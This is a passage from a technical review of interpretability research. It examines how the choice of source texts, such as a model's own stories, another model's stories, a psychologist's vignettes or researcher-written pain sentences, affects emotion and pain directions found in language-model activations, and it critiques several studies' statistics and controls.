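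Apertus's stories are also longer on average, at about 215 words to Gemma's 144, and their lengths vary more, from 65 to 665 words compared with 81 to 298. If the researchers averaged activations from the 50th token onwards, as the original study did, a 65-word story would leave only a few dozen tokens to average. Length could therefore account for some of the difference between the writers.

### How much weight the peaks can bear

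Each figure in the table is the highest from 31 layers for Apertus or 40 for Gemma, which biases the figures upward. At any given layer, a correlation of 0.20 across 171 emotions would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If Gemma's 40 layers were independent, the best of them would reach 0.20 by chance about a quarter of the time. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the actual probability is lower, but Apertus's stories still give only weak evidence of any arousal axis. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.43 on Gemma's stories are too high to result from chance and picking the best layer. From layer 6 on, Apertus had a higher arousal correlation on Gemma's stories than on its own at every layer except 22 and 31, so that difference does not depend on picking a layer.

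The result for valence is less secure. Averaged over all layers, the appendix values for Apertus are 0.29 on its own stories and 0.34 on Gemma's, and those for Gemma are 0.34 on its own stories and 0.20 on Apertus's. Own stories therefore lead by about 0.05, mostly because of Gemma's first 12 layers, where its own stories already produce a clear valence axis and Apertus's mostly do not. Which model wrote the stories still makes a larger difference, with Gemma's scoring about 0.09 higher than Apertus's. An average over all layers is not obviously better than the peak, since it includes many layers where the measure may not work, but it does show that the exact tie in the peaks partly depends on how one summarises the data.

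The measure may miss valence that the model does represent, because it detects valence only when valence is the largest difference among the emotion vectors. On Gemma's own stories, the valence correlation fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. Layers only add to the activation, so the model is unlikely to have discarded valence in one layer. More likely, some other difference grew large enough to replace valence as the first component. Hollowell notes that Gemma's overall arrangement of the emotions shows no sharp transition across the layers, which supports this explanation. On Apertus's own stories, the correlation stayed at about 0.015 from layer 2 to layer 8, and this constancy also suggests that something unrelated to emotion dominates the first component there. A probe fitted to the valence ratings at each layer would better test whether the information is present.

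The layer also determines whether valence and arousal appear together. On Gemma's stories, Apertus reached correlations of 0.76 for valence and 0.45 for arousal at layer 26. Gemma's arousal correlation on its own stories peaked at layer 36, where its valence correlation was only 0.12. Its best layer for both was layer 4, at 0.67 for valence and 0.41 for arousal. On Apertus's stories, no layer of either model had correlations close to these.

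The sample is also small, with nine stories per emotion compared with 1,200 in the original design, and this weakens the control for topic. Nine stories cannot cover all 100 topics, so topics no longer cancel when the average over emotions is subtracted. The paper's description is ambiguous, because it mentions nine stories per emotion and also nine per topic. Taken literally, this would mean that each emotion had a single topic, and the vector for "afraid" might largely represent the topic of its stories, such as an eviction notice. If there are instead nine stories for each combination of emotion and topic, the total would be 153,900 and the topics would be balanced.

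The neutral comparison used 40 texts, while Hollowell used 500 dialogues. The comparison with Claude is also looser than the similar numbers make it seem. The appendix marks correlations of about 0.15 as statistically significant, which would require far more rated words than the 45 used for Claude's valence correlation of 0.81. Using more ratings does not necessarily weaken the arousal correlation, though, since Hollowell still found 0.64 with ratings for 161 of the emotions.

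Two models are too few to rule out a benefit from matching in general. The sampling error on each arousal correlation is around ±0.13, so the experiment could easily miss a small benefit even in these two. It also included no stories by people and no steering, so it cannot show whether vectors from a model's own stories change its behaviour more effectively than vectors from other stories.

### The case for a model's own text

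The main argument for matching is that a model's own text is typical of what it produces, so its activations on that text should be typical too. Text from elsewhere may put the model in an unusual state, and a vector computed from those activations may describe that state. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) makes this argument for sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When the training text is unlike what the model would produce, an autoencoder may learn peculiarities of the dataset, which the paper calls "fake features". It proposes training on text the model generates instead.

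The argument is weaker for concept vectors than for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder has to find features in unlabeled text, but a concept vector is a difference between two means, so oddities common to both sets of text cancel. Matching the text to the model therefore helps only if the model represents the concept itself differently in its own text.

Some evidence suggests that models process their own text differently from other models' text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five instruction-tuned models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions, which is low when the model is confident. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the result can't be due to one model writing more predictable text than the others.

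The effect grew with model size, from close to zero at about two billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (A nat is a unit of entropy, and a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats.) Apertus and Gemma are near the small end of this range, so even if matching matters for emotion vectors, these two may be too small to show it. Base models showed no such effect, so it probably has no bearing on Hollowell's Gemma-2-27B.

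In a further experiment, more relevant to concept vectors, G. and Lindsey looked for the directions along which activations vary with the model's surprise at the latest token and with its uncertainty about the next one. They kept the model and the chat format fixed and changed only whether the assistant's turns were the model's own or came from a smaller Qwen model. The directions for own text and for foreign text were nearly perpendicular. Nobody has shown that emotions behave the same way, and surprise is more closely tied to authorship than grief is. If emotions did behave this way, a grief vector from a model's own stories would barely respond to grief in anyone else's, and the right source would depend on the purpose. Researchers monitoring a model's own output would need self-written text, and those detecting grief in users' messages would need text written by people.

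The premise that a model's own text is the most typical for it also fails in some cases. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that Ministral-3-8B-Instruct mostly assigned lower perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, to human summaries than to its own. The emotion stories have a similar weakness, since a story may be far from anything the model would have written without the prompt that asked for it.

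### The case against matching

Hollowell kept Claude as the writer so that differences between stories would not be mistaken for differences between models. In the table, Apertus scores 0.21 for arousal when it reads its own stories (first row) but 0.45 when it reads Gemma's (second row), so the low score came from the stories rather than from Apertus as a reader. If van der Ben and colleagues had used the matched design, in which each model reads only its own stories, they would have had only the 0.21 and Gemma's 0.43 (third row), and would naturally have concluded that Gemma represents arousal about twice as strongly as Apertus.

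The same problem affects a result from Jeong, who compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, again using the average cosine between emotion vectors. Instruction tuning reduced the cosine from 0.63 to 0.44 when the vectors were taken while the model wrote, but only from 0.67 to 0.60 when they came from fixed passages. In Mistral 7B, tuning made no real difference under either procedure. He concludes that instruction tuning amplifies emotion during writing in some model families. The tuned Llama may also have followed the prompt better and written stories that were easier to tell apart. To distinguish these explanations, the base version would have to read the tuned version's stories. In his later comparison of twelve models, Jeong gave every model the same passages, which avoids the problem.

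Self-written text can also make authorship a confound. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), Ackerman and Panickssery contrasted the model's activations on pairs of model-written and human-written texts and found a direction linked to claims of authorship. When they removed it at layer 16, the probability that the model would claim a text as its own fell from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who wrote the text. If all the stories in a study are self-written, subtracting the overall average removes this authorship component. The component remains if the model wrote the emotional stories but the neutral texts come from the web. If it is then as large as each emotion's own component and perpendicular to all of them, any two otherwise unrelated emotion vectors will have a cosine of 0.5.

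But when one writer supplies the stories for all models, the result depends on the choice of writer. If Apertus had been the only writer, van der Ben and colleagues would have found almost no arousal axis in either model. Hollowell accepts this and treats his own arousal correlation of 0.67 on Claude's stories as a third value in the same pattern. He also cites a 2026 study by Maheswaran and Desarkar in which emotion vectors from different datasets could replace one another with little loss, so the source may matter less for other uses of the vectors.

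The four conditions could support a more direct test than correlations with human ratings. For each reader, one could compute the cosine between the fear vectors built from its own stories and from the other model's, then check how well each vector detects fear in the stories it was not built from. A vector that worked only on its own writer's stories would have failed to isolate fear, even if results for the 171 emotions correlated strongly with human ratings.

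## Vignettes written by a clinical psychologist

A person can also write texts that convey an emotion without naming it. Clinical psychologists use short scenes like this, called vignettes. Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote every vignette in *Whether, Not Which* himself and fed them to six language models. In one, a table is laid for two, with one untouched plate and cold coffee. Across from the woman's seat are a man's photo and a small urn, which suggest grief. Keeman wanted to know whether a probe that responds to "I was devastated" detects a representation of grief or only the word "devastated".

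### Detection and classification without emotion words

The study covers eight emotions, the most intense forms of the primary emotions in Robert Plutchik's classification: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Keeman took 80 texts with emotion words, ten per emotion, from crowd-enVENT, a crowdsourced collection. He also wrote 96 vignettes without emotion words, twelve per emotion, and 96 matching neutral scenes. He trained linear probes at every layer, some to tell the vignettes from the neutral scenes and others to tell the eight emotions apart. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer. The last two columns are for eight-way probes trained on one set of texts and tested on the other.

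| Model | Vignette or neutral | Eight emotions, crowdsourced texts | Eight emotions, vignettes | Crowdsourced to vignettes | Vignettes to crowdsourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
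| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |

The probes separated vignettes from neutral scenes almost perfectly in every model, and they did so within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder without emotion words. AUROC fell by between 1.1 and 6.6%, and it fell least in the larger models. (Keeman compares these scores with a chance level of 12.5%, but that is the chance level for accuracy with eight classes. For AUROC it is 0.5.)

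He concludes that the models use one robust mechanism to detect emotional significance and another, which relies partly on keywords, to identify the emotion. A single mechanism could give the same scores, because separating emotional scenes from neutral ones is easier than separating eight emotions from one another. The paper's title also understates the models' abilities. Scores of 0.93 to 0.99 mean that the activations carry a good deal of information about which emotion a vignette conveys.

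Differences other than emotion words may contribute to the fall of 1 to 7%. The crowdsourced texts were written by many people rather than one, their topics were not controlled and, judging by Keeman's examples, they are in the first person, while the vignettes are all in the third. To isolate the effect of emotion words, one would have to add words like "furious" or "devastated" to the vignettes and run the probes again.

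The scores on the vignettes may also be too high. If Keeman split the vignettes at random within each emotion, as he did the crowdsourced texts, then for most test vignettes the training set contained two or three others with the same emotion and topic area. The probe could then score well by detecting bereavement, for example, rather than grief. Holding out whole topic areas, as Barenholtz did with story topics, would be a stricter test.

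Another complication is that Keeman read the activations where the model is about to label the emotion, so a probe can read the upcoming answer. He put each text into an emotion-classification prompt, after two worked examples that contain emotion words, and took the activation at the colon after "Answer". Attention from that position went mostly to punctuation, the start of the prompt and the labels "joy" and "sadness" from the examples. Leaving out the examples made almost no difference in the one model he checked. Detection already succeeds at layers 3 to 6, which is probably too early for a finished answer, so this concern applies more to the eight-way scores. Because of this setup, vectors from Keeman's activations would differ from Hollowell's in token position and task as well as in the source of the texts.

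The transfer scores are the most relevant to the choice of source, because a probe trained to detect rage in one set of texts should also detect it in the other. The vignette probes transferred better in all six models, and Keeman infers that keyword-free texts capture a purer signal. But part of the vignette probes' advantage arises because the crowdsourced texts are easier to classify. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the crowdsourced probe scored 0.124 lower on the vignettes than a probe trained on vignettes (0.809 against 0.933). The vignette probe scored 0.075 lower on the crowdsourced texts than a probe trained on them (0.924 against 0.999).

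By this measure, the vignettes still score higher in every model. The difference is 0.05 to 0.06 in the two 1B models and 0.004 to 0.022 in the other four. Keeman gives two sets of transfer scores for the Llama-3-8B models, which differ by up to 0.02, so the smallest differences mean little. We would expect the larger differences if texts with emotion words let a small model's probe depend on those words.

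### Vivid scenes without emotion

Keeman acknowledges that his neutral scenes are flatter than the vignettes, which are rich in sensory detail, so a probe might separate the two by vividness. To test this, he wrote 24 texts that describe tidal flats, a printing press, a morning market and the like in similar detail but with nothing at stake for anyone. They average about 105 words, compared with 116 for the vignettes. The probe for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, against 0.999 for the vignettes. The highest probability among the 24 was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

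The 0.999 comes from the same vignettes he used to train the probe, so it overstates the contrast. The 0.04 is sound because he did not train the probe on the vivid texts, and it makes vividness an unlikely explanation, at least in the one model for which he reports the check.

The control does not rule out a probe that responds to conflict, wrongdoing or bad news. The neutral scenes have people but no trouble, and the vivid texts have neither, so such a probe would pass both tests. A vignette about a man who discovers a theft and does not care would help to separate how serious an event is from how the character feels about it. Keeman's claim does not depend on this distinction because it concerns emotional significance in general, but identifying a vector for rage does.

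He also tracked the vivid texts through the layers. Their average score fell from 0.32 at what he calls the token embeddings, before any layer has run, to 0.04 by layer 10. He takes this as evidence that the model computes a meaning that word statistics miss. However, the embedding of a colon is the same in every prompt, so scores read there could not vary between texts. The figures probably come from after the first layer, which has already mixed in information from other words. The later layers do seem to improve on that mixture, but the figures don't show how well the words alone would do.

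### Moving activations from one text to another

Keeman tested whether the model uses the information his probes pick up by copying the activation at the answer position from a run on one text into a run on another, a technique called activation patching. He counted a patch as successful if the model's answer shifted towards the emotion of the source text. In the three models he tabulates, the best success rates were 75 to 87.5% between crowdsourced texts and 44.6 to 62.5% between vignettes. When he copied from a crowdsourced text into a run on a vignette, the success rate was 87.5% if the two texts had the same emotion and 100% if they had different emotions.

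Keeman interprets the 100% success rate as evidence that the patch carries a general signal of emotional significance, and that the model then works out the right emotion from the vignette. But his definition of success suggests otherwise. If an activation from a text about rage moves the answer for a grief vignette towards rage, the patch carries information about rage specifically. Pairs with the same emotion can't distinguish the two interpretations, because both predict the same answer. He also had only 17 pairs with different emotions and 8 with the same one, and a rate of 87.5% from 8 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of 53 to 98%. The experiment does show that an activation from a crowdsourced text works when patched into a run on a vignette, so the model must represent the two kinds of text compatibly just before it answers.

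He also disabled single layers. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, disabling one attention layer reduced accuracy by 52.5% on the crowdsourced texts and by 91.7% on the vignettes. By his threshold of a 20% loss, 12 of the model's 16 attention layers were critical for the vignettes and only one for the crowdsourced texts. So the smallest model seems to need more of its layers to classify a vignette, which is evidence against a simple word lookup. But disabling any layer would also change more answers on the vignettes if the model was less certain of them to begin with. In the larger models, few single layers mattered for either kind of text.

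### A test with too few vignettes

In four of the six models, the activations clustered more by set (crowdsourced text or vignette) than by emotion. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the base version of Gemma-2-9B, they clustered more by emotion. The silhouette score, which was used to measure clustering, compares each text's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. This tends to lower the score for emotion, because with eight groups instead of two, another group is more likely to be nearby. Even so, the result is a reason not to take the emotional texts from one source and the comparison texts from another.

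Keeman then asked whether vignettes about one emotion resemble one another across topic areas more than they resemble vignettes about other emotions. He estimated from simulations that four vignettes per topic area gave him an 80% chance of detecting a difference in cosine similarity of 0.009 or more. Most of the differences he observed were between 0.001 and 0.005, which he had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting. None of the 48 tests, one for each emotion in each model, remained significant after he corrected for the number of tests.

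Grief came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.006 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.004 in the base Gemma. Both results come from the same twelve grief vignettes, and a peculiarity of those vignettes would affect both models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Keeman treats the question as open and estimates that an adequate test would need about three times as many vignettes, or twelve per topic area.

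### A larger set with matched neutrals

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) releases a set of 480 texts that includes the original vignettes. The core of the set is 192 vignettes, four for each combination of eight emotions and six domains. The domains are financial betrayal, professional violation, medical or institutional failure, caregiving, inheritance and public witness. For the original grief vignettes, Keeman had named bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship, which do not fit neatly into these six domains. He intends each domain to work with every emotion, so that a probe for rage cannot succeed by recognising stories about money. The events within a domain still have to change with the emotion, as they do with the shared premises in the story method.

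Each of the 192 vignettes has a neutral twin with the same characters, setting and objects and about the same length. Another 48 vignettes convey a moderate emotion, with two for each emotion in three of the domains. They describe similar situations, but the event is less severe, its facts are ambiguous or it happened longer ago. Researchers can use them to check whether a vector's response grows with the strength of the emotion, though they have no neutral twins. The last 48 texts are vivid narratives without emotion, such as an account of a lathe cutting brass, and extend the earlier set of 24.

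The new set has 192 vignettes, twice the original 96, though Keeman describes it as a fourfold expansion. It still has four vignettes for each combination of emotion and domain, the number he had blamed for the inconclusive test. Each emotion now has 24 vignettes, up from 12, but would have 36 if he had tripled the set as he recommended.

### The college fund

In the rage vignette that Keeman prints, a man has thrown papers on the floor. The papers show that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed for six withdrawals over nine months, each just small enough to avoid a report. The brother made the most recent withdrawal the same week he sat at the man's table and urged him to put in more money. The man picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again.

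In the neutral version of the vignette, the man has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by 4%, his brother co-signed the account, and the six entries are automatic deposits, the latest from a week when the two men met for dinner. The man checks the account on his phone, sets it aside and updates a spreadsheet. Keeman counts 82 words in the vignette and 81 in the neutral version.

This is a much closer match than Claude's stories offer, since stories about the same premise share little more than one line of plot. But a good deal besides the rage still differs within the pair:

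- The vignette describes a theft and a deception, and the twin describes neither.
- Money leaves the account in the vignette and enters it in the twin.
- Only the vignette reports something that the brother said.
- The man hesitates over the phone in the vignette and finishes a task in the twin.
- The vignette has eight sentences and ends with three of five words each, while the twin has six and ends with one of 24.

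A writer could easily even out the sentence lengths, but removing the theft would also remove most of the rage, because the vignette conveys the rage through the theft. Whenever a text conveys an emotion only through a situation, the two change together.

Averaging over pairs reduces the effect of details that occur in only one pair. Suppose the activations of a vignette and its twin differ by the emotion plus an incidental component of equal length that varies independently between pairs. Over 24 pairs, the incidental component shrinks to 1/√24, or about 0.2, of the emotion's length, and the averaged vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the emotion. But if every rage vignette includes someone the character trusted doing wrong, averaging does not shrink the component for that shared detail. At half the emotion's length, that component would by itself lower the cosine to 0.89.

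Subtracting the neutral twins from the rage vignettes gives a vector that includes everything that distinguishes emotional scenes from neutral ones, and the grief vector shares much of that. If the shared part is twice as long as the part specific to each emotion, and all the parts are perpendicular, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.8. The story method removes the shared part by subtracting the average over all emotions. Researchers could do the same with the eight vectors from the vignettes, or keep the shared part to detect emotion in general. Keeman's experiments used trained probes, so they don't show how well difference-of-means vectors from his pairs would detect an emotion or whether they would steer a model.

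### What the ban on emotion words leaves in

Keeman gives what he calls a strong guarantee that the presence of emotion words cannot explain any difference inside a model between a vignette and its twin. He excluded the name of the emotion, its close synonyms, their variants and phrases such as "lost his temper", then checked every vignette against a list of emotion words and rewrote those that failed. The guarantee seems to hold as he words it, but it does not cover words about the situation, such as "withdrawal" or "died".

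Such words alone partly separate the two sets. VADER, which scores a text by looking up its words in a list of positive and negative terms, rated the vignettes as more negative than the neutral scenes (p = 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁰). The test statistic corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69. Keeman ran the same comparison with a small language model trained to classify emotions, and the statistic for that test corresponds to 0.73. He concludes that the emotion is in the situation rather than the vocabulary and that detecting it requires a contextual model. On these figures, the contextual model did only slightly better than the word list.

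He replies that none of the 441 strongly positive or negative words that VADER recognised names an emotion. The most frequent were "hand", "block" and "clean", and "death" and "died" were also among the top ten. VADER also got the direction wrong for most of the emotions. Its median score was −0.450 for amazement, which should be positive, and +0.044 for rage, which should be negative. These results show that VADER cannot identify which emotion a vignette conveys, but a probe can separate emotional scenes from neutral ones without identifying the emotion. It could respond to words for death, loss and violation wherever they occur. VADER's measure of negative vocabulary is almost three times as high for the vignettes as for the neutral scenes (0.031 against 0.011).

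The vivid narratives are partial evidence that the probe does not rely on negative words. Like the vignettes, they contain words that VADER counts as negative, such as "error" and "block", and VADER separates them from the ordinary neutral scenes about as well as it separates the vignettes, with an AUROC of 0.68. A probe that relied on such words should respond to vivid narratives too, but in the earlier study Keeman's probe scored 24 of them close to 0. However, an account of a lathe is unlikely to mention death or betrayal, so this evidence does not rule out reliance on the words that matter most.

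A second word list, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, assigns words to Plutchik's eight emotions. By this list, emotion words were slightly less common in the vignettes (6.0%) than in the neutral scenes (7.1%), and its labels did not reliably distinguish the eight emotions. Both tools ignore any word not on their lists. Averaged static word vectors use nearly every word, so they are a stricter test of whether the vocabulary reveals the emotion.

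### Seven labels for eight emotions

The classifier Keeman used named the right emotion for 82.5% of the crowdsourced texts but only 5.2% of the vignettes. He takes this to mean that the vignettes reveal that something emotional is happening but not which emotion. However, the classifier has no obvious label for two of the eight target emotions, admiration and vigilance. According to its model page, Hugging Face's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, it chooses between anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. If only the obvious labels for the other six emotions counted as correct, the highest possible score would be 75%. The classifier scored 82.5% on the crowdsourced texts (66 out of 80), so Keeman must have accepted a substitute label for admiration, vigilance or both.

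The neutral label probably did more to lower the score. It is never the right answer for a vignette, yet the classifier gave it an average probability of about 0.56. A classifier that often answers "neutral" can easily fall below the 14.3% that Keeman uses as the chance level, even if it can tell some of the emotions apart. Most of the remaining probability went to disgust. If the classifier had answered "disgust" every time, it would have been right about the 24 loathing vignettes and scored 12.5%. Its actual score of 5.2% corresponds to ten correct answers.

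The classifier is also poorly suited to this kind of text. According to Hugging Face, its training data came from Twitter, Reddit, students' self-reports and television dialogue, and it reached 66% accuracy on held-out texts from the same sources. The language models in Keeman's first study did far better, with AUROCs of at least 0.93 for the eight emotions, so the vignettes contain evidence about which emotion they convey. A fairer check would leave out admiration and vigilance, ignore the neutral label and count how often the correct emotion scores highest among the remaining six labels.

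### One writer and no independent readers

The low score could also mean that some vignettes do not clearly convey the intended emotion. A man who finds his daughter's college fund empty may feel rage, but he may also feel shock or despair. Ratings by independent readers would show whether the vignettes convey the intended emotion, but Keeman reports none for either set. He cites published vignettes for which readers identified the intended emotion more than 80% of the time, and he plans a study with several clinicians. In the meantime, he counts the models' near-perfect detection as support for the vignettes. This reasoning is circular if the vignettes are meant to test whether models detect emotion. Hollowell also had only one reader, himself, but he was not judging his own work because Claude had written the stories.

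All 480 texts come from one writer, who knew which were emotional, so any habit he has only in emotional scenes will enter the vectors, as a racing heart does in Claude's stories about fear. Both rage vignettes that Keeman describes have papers strewn about, one over a floor and the other across a conference table. Two vignettes out of 24 do not establish a habit, but they show how one could arise. The neutral counterpart of the college fund vignette also has papers, so it cancels out the papers but not the throwing.

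Keeman names further risks. The loathing vignettes contain dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", that may accompany disgust in ordinary text. Scenes of admiration and amazement may simply be more interesting than their twins. All the vignettes are in the third person, and he warns that first-person texts may be processed differently. Claude's stories use both first and third person, which is an advantage if the vectors are to detect emotion in messages from users, who mostly write about themselves.

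The vignettes are also too short for the story method's rule of averaging activations from the 50th token onward. At a typical 1.3 tokens per word, the rage vignette has about 107 tokens, so the rule would discard nearly half of it, including the empty account and the six withdrawals. Activations at later tokens can still reflect those events, but the remaining words are about the brother's advice and the phone. A vignette of 116 words, the average in the first set, would lose about a third of its tokens. A fair comparison with Claude's stories would need a rule for choosing tokens that suits both lengths.

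### Whether earlier stories named their emotions

Keeman says his set of vignettes is needed because the texts other researchers use, including the synthetic stories of Sofroniew and colleagues, all mark the emotion with words. His research group, Keido Labs, makes the same claim about every prior study. The claim is wrong about those stories, because Claude was told not to use such words when writing them, and Hollowell found none in his sample.

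The claim applies more strongly to stories written by weaker models. For his test on emotion stories, Barenholtz used a replication by Ogunlana, who gave the same prompt to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ogunlana discarded 493 of the 1,300 generated texts, almost all because they named an emotion.

Claude's prompt invites bodily sensations and thoughts, while Keeman's rules for the original vignettes also exclude descriptions of inner states. The man with the empty college fund keeps picking up his phone, but the vignette doesn't mention a pounding heart or a clenched jaw. The vignettes therefore avoid the stock symptoms that seem to dominate Hollowell's fear vectors, but they rely more on events to convey the emotion.

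## How much averaged word vectors recover from both kinds of text

To find out how much information a text's vocabulary carries, Barenholtz reran published analyses of language models, replacing the activations with static word vectors and keeping the rest of each procedure as close to the original as he could. His cases include both short researcher-written sentences about pain and model-written stories about emotion.

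### Why a word average sets a floor

Barenholtz used three published sets of static vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which give each word 300 numbers. To represent a text of N words, he averaged the vectors e(w) of its words:

x = (e(w₁) + … + e(w_N))/N.

A direction v then gives the text the score

v·x = (v·e(w₁) + … + v·e(w_N))/N.

Each word therefore has a fixed score, v·e(w), and the text's score is the average over its words, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score. If a difference of means computed from such averages separates texts about grief from other texts, vocabulary alone was enough to separate them.

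The result is a lower bound on what word associations can recover, because averaging discards so much information. A better record of those associations, such as one that gave "sharp" different vectors in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", might recover more. Barenholtz found an example in his analysis of place names and historical figures. Averaged word vectors explained about half the variance in the places' coordinates and in the figures' years of death, while activations from Llama-2-7B explained 87% and 78%. He then tried the static vectors that Wikipedia2Vec assigns to each place or person instead of each word. On the names they cover, these explained 79% and 80%, against about 89% and 82% for Llama-2-7B. The comparison favours the static vectors because each is already matched to the right person or place, while the model has to identify them from the name. Still, a gap between word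 averages and a language model may partly reflect how crude the averages are.

The floor also doesn't show how a language model computes its activations. The model may infer grief from a story's events even if the words alone would have been enough to identify it.

### Short sentences about pain

The pain sentences come from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The core set has 200 sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other five are controls: fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad events in the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral statements. "The knife slices into my finger" is a pain sentence, and "The footsteps behind me get closer" is a fear sentence. Each sentence ends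 with "I feel:", and the researchers read the activation at the last token.

Tagliabue and colleagues write that they built the dataset, but they don't say who wrote the sentences. They credit the study plan and methods to the human authors and disclose that Claude and GPT models helped with coding, brainstorming and analysis. The sentences are best classed as researcher-written, although the disclosure doesn't rule out that a model drafted some of them.

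The set has two versions, one in natural wording and one in a rigid template with matched verbs and lengths, where only one or two key words change between categories. The table gives held-out AUROCs for both, along with Barenholtz's results for two sets of texts about emotion. The keyword scores come from a public review of the pain study, in which contributors tried several simple classifiers based on surface vocabulary.

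| Texts | Written by | Keywords | Averaged word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, natural wording | Researchers | 0.73 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain, template | Researchers | 0.67 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Stories, 12 emotions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | not run | 0.84–0.88 | not run |
| Comments, 27 emotions | Reddit users | not run | 0.79–0.82 | not run |

Averaged word vectors contain no information about grammar or word order, yet they close about half the gap between keywords and the language models in separating pain from the controls. This makes it hard to maintain the reviewers' conclusion, which they based on their keyword scores, that the separation is not lexical.

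Tight matching did not prevent this. The template lowered the word averages' scores by about 0.08 and the language models' scores by nearly as much. A template can equalise every word except the ones that express the concept, and those words are enough to sort most of the sentences.

The template did make the resulting word direction nearly useless on other kinds of text. It did not separate held-out pain sentences from statements about everyday life or from descriptions of intense positive experiences (AUROC 0.44 to 0.60). The direction built from the natural sentences separated pain better from everyday statements (0.82 to 0.88) than from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71). Tagliabue and colleagues report that both versions of their pain direction separated pain from both sets in all 25 models, but do not give the scores. The language models' clearest advantage over averaged word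 vectors is therefore on kinds of text that were not used to build the direction.

Averaged word vectors also pass a control that at first seems to require some grasp of grammar. To test whether their direction responds to injury rather than pain, Tagliabue and colleagues added sentences that describe an injury and state that the person feels no pain. In standardised units, ordinary pain sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 in the language models, and the painless injuries scored between −0.4 and 0.3. With word averages, the pain sentences scored about 0.7 and the painless injuries between −0.67 and −0.07. Presumably the words that convey the absence of pain lower the average. Adding a negation changes a sentence's vocabulary too, so it does not rule out vocabulary as the explanation for the scores.

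### The comparison texts change the answer

The similarity between Tagliabue and colleagues' pain and fear directions depends on which comparison sentences they use. They describe the pain direction as nearly orthogonal to fear, based on an average cosine of 0.12. For that figure, they computed the pain direction by subtracting the mean of all five controls, which include the fear sentences, and the fear direction by subtracting the mean of only the neutral sentences. When they used the neutral sentences for both, the cosine rose to 0.58.

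A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the mean activation is a + p for pain, a + f for fear, a + e for negative emotion and a + w for bad events in the world, where a is what all unpleasant texts share. Let it be b for bodily sensations and 0 for neutral statements, and let all these components have length 1 and be perpendicular. Subtracting the mean of the five controls from the pain mean gives

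v_pain = (a + p) − (3a + f + e + w + b)/5 = 0.4a + p − 0.2(f + e + w + b).

The fear vector is a + f. Its dot product with v_pain is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and dividing by the two lengths, 1.15 and 1.41, gives a cosine of 0.12. If neutral sentences are the comparison for both, the vectors are a + p and a + f, and their cosine is 0.5. The table lists the toy values beside the measured ones.

| Comparison texts | Toy example | Language models | Word averages |
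|---|---|---|---|
| All five controls for pain, neutral for fear | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Neutral for both | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| All five controls for both | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |

The toy example omits the step in which the researchers remove the main directions of variation among the controls, so the close match is partly luck. But it shows that pain and fear can share half of what sets each of them apart from neutral text and still have a cosine of 0.12. The low value is mostly a result of the subtraction. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge this in a later version of the paper, concluding that the pain vectors share a substantial component with fear and negative emotion. Their claim is now about what remains after that component is removed.

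Emotional states missing from the controls behave differently. Sadness is not among the five, and its cosine with the pain direction was 0.38, the highest of any control. Tagliabue and colleagues attribute this to sadness being close to psychological suffering. In the toy example, however, any unpleasant state left out of the controls would have a cosine of 0.25 with pain, about twice that of fear, so part of the overlap may come from the omission. Word averages gave only 0.10 to 0.19 for sadness, so the language models seem to add something here. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of whether models report pain states that researchers inject into them, gives the pain direction's cosines in Llama-3.1-8B as 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. A pain direction closer to joy than to anger makes more sense as a result of subtraction than as a reflection of how the feelings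 relate. The controls contain plenty of anger and no joy, so subtracting them leaves in whatever joy and pain have in common, perhaps intensity.

The right comparison set depends on the question. Subtracting other unpleasant texts helps to pick out pain among them, while measuring how similar a model's representations of pain and fear are requires the same baseline for both directions. Claude's stories and Keeman's vignettes come with different comparison texts, so a fair test of the writers has to use the same comparison set for both.

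### Stories and comments without emotion words

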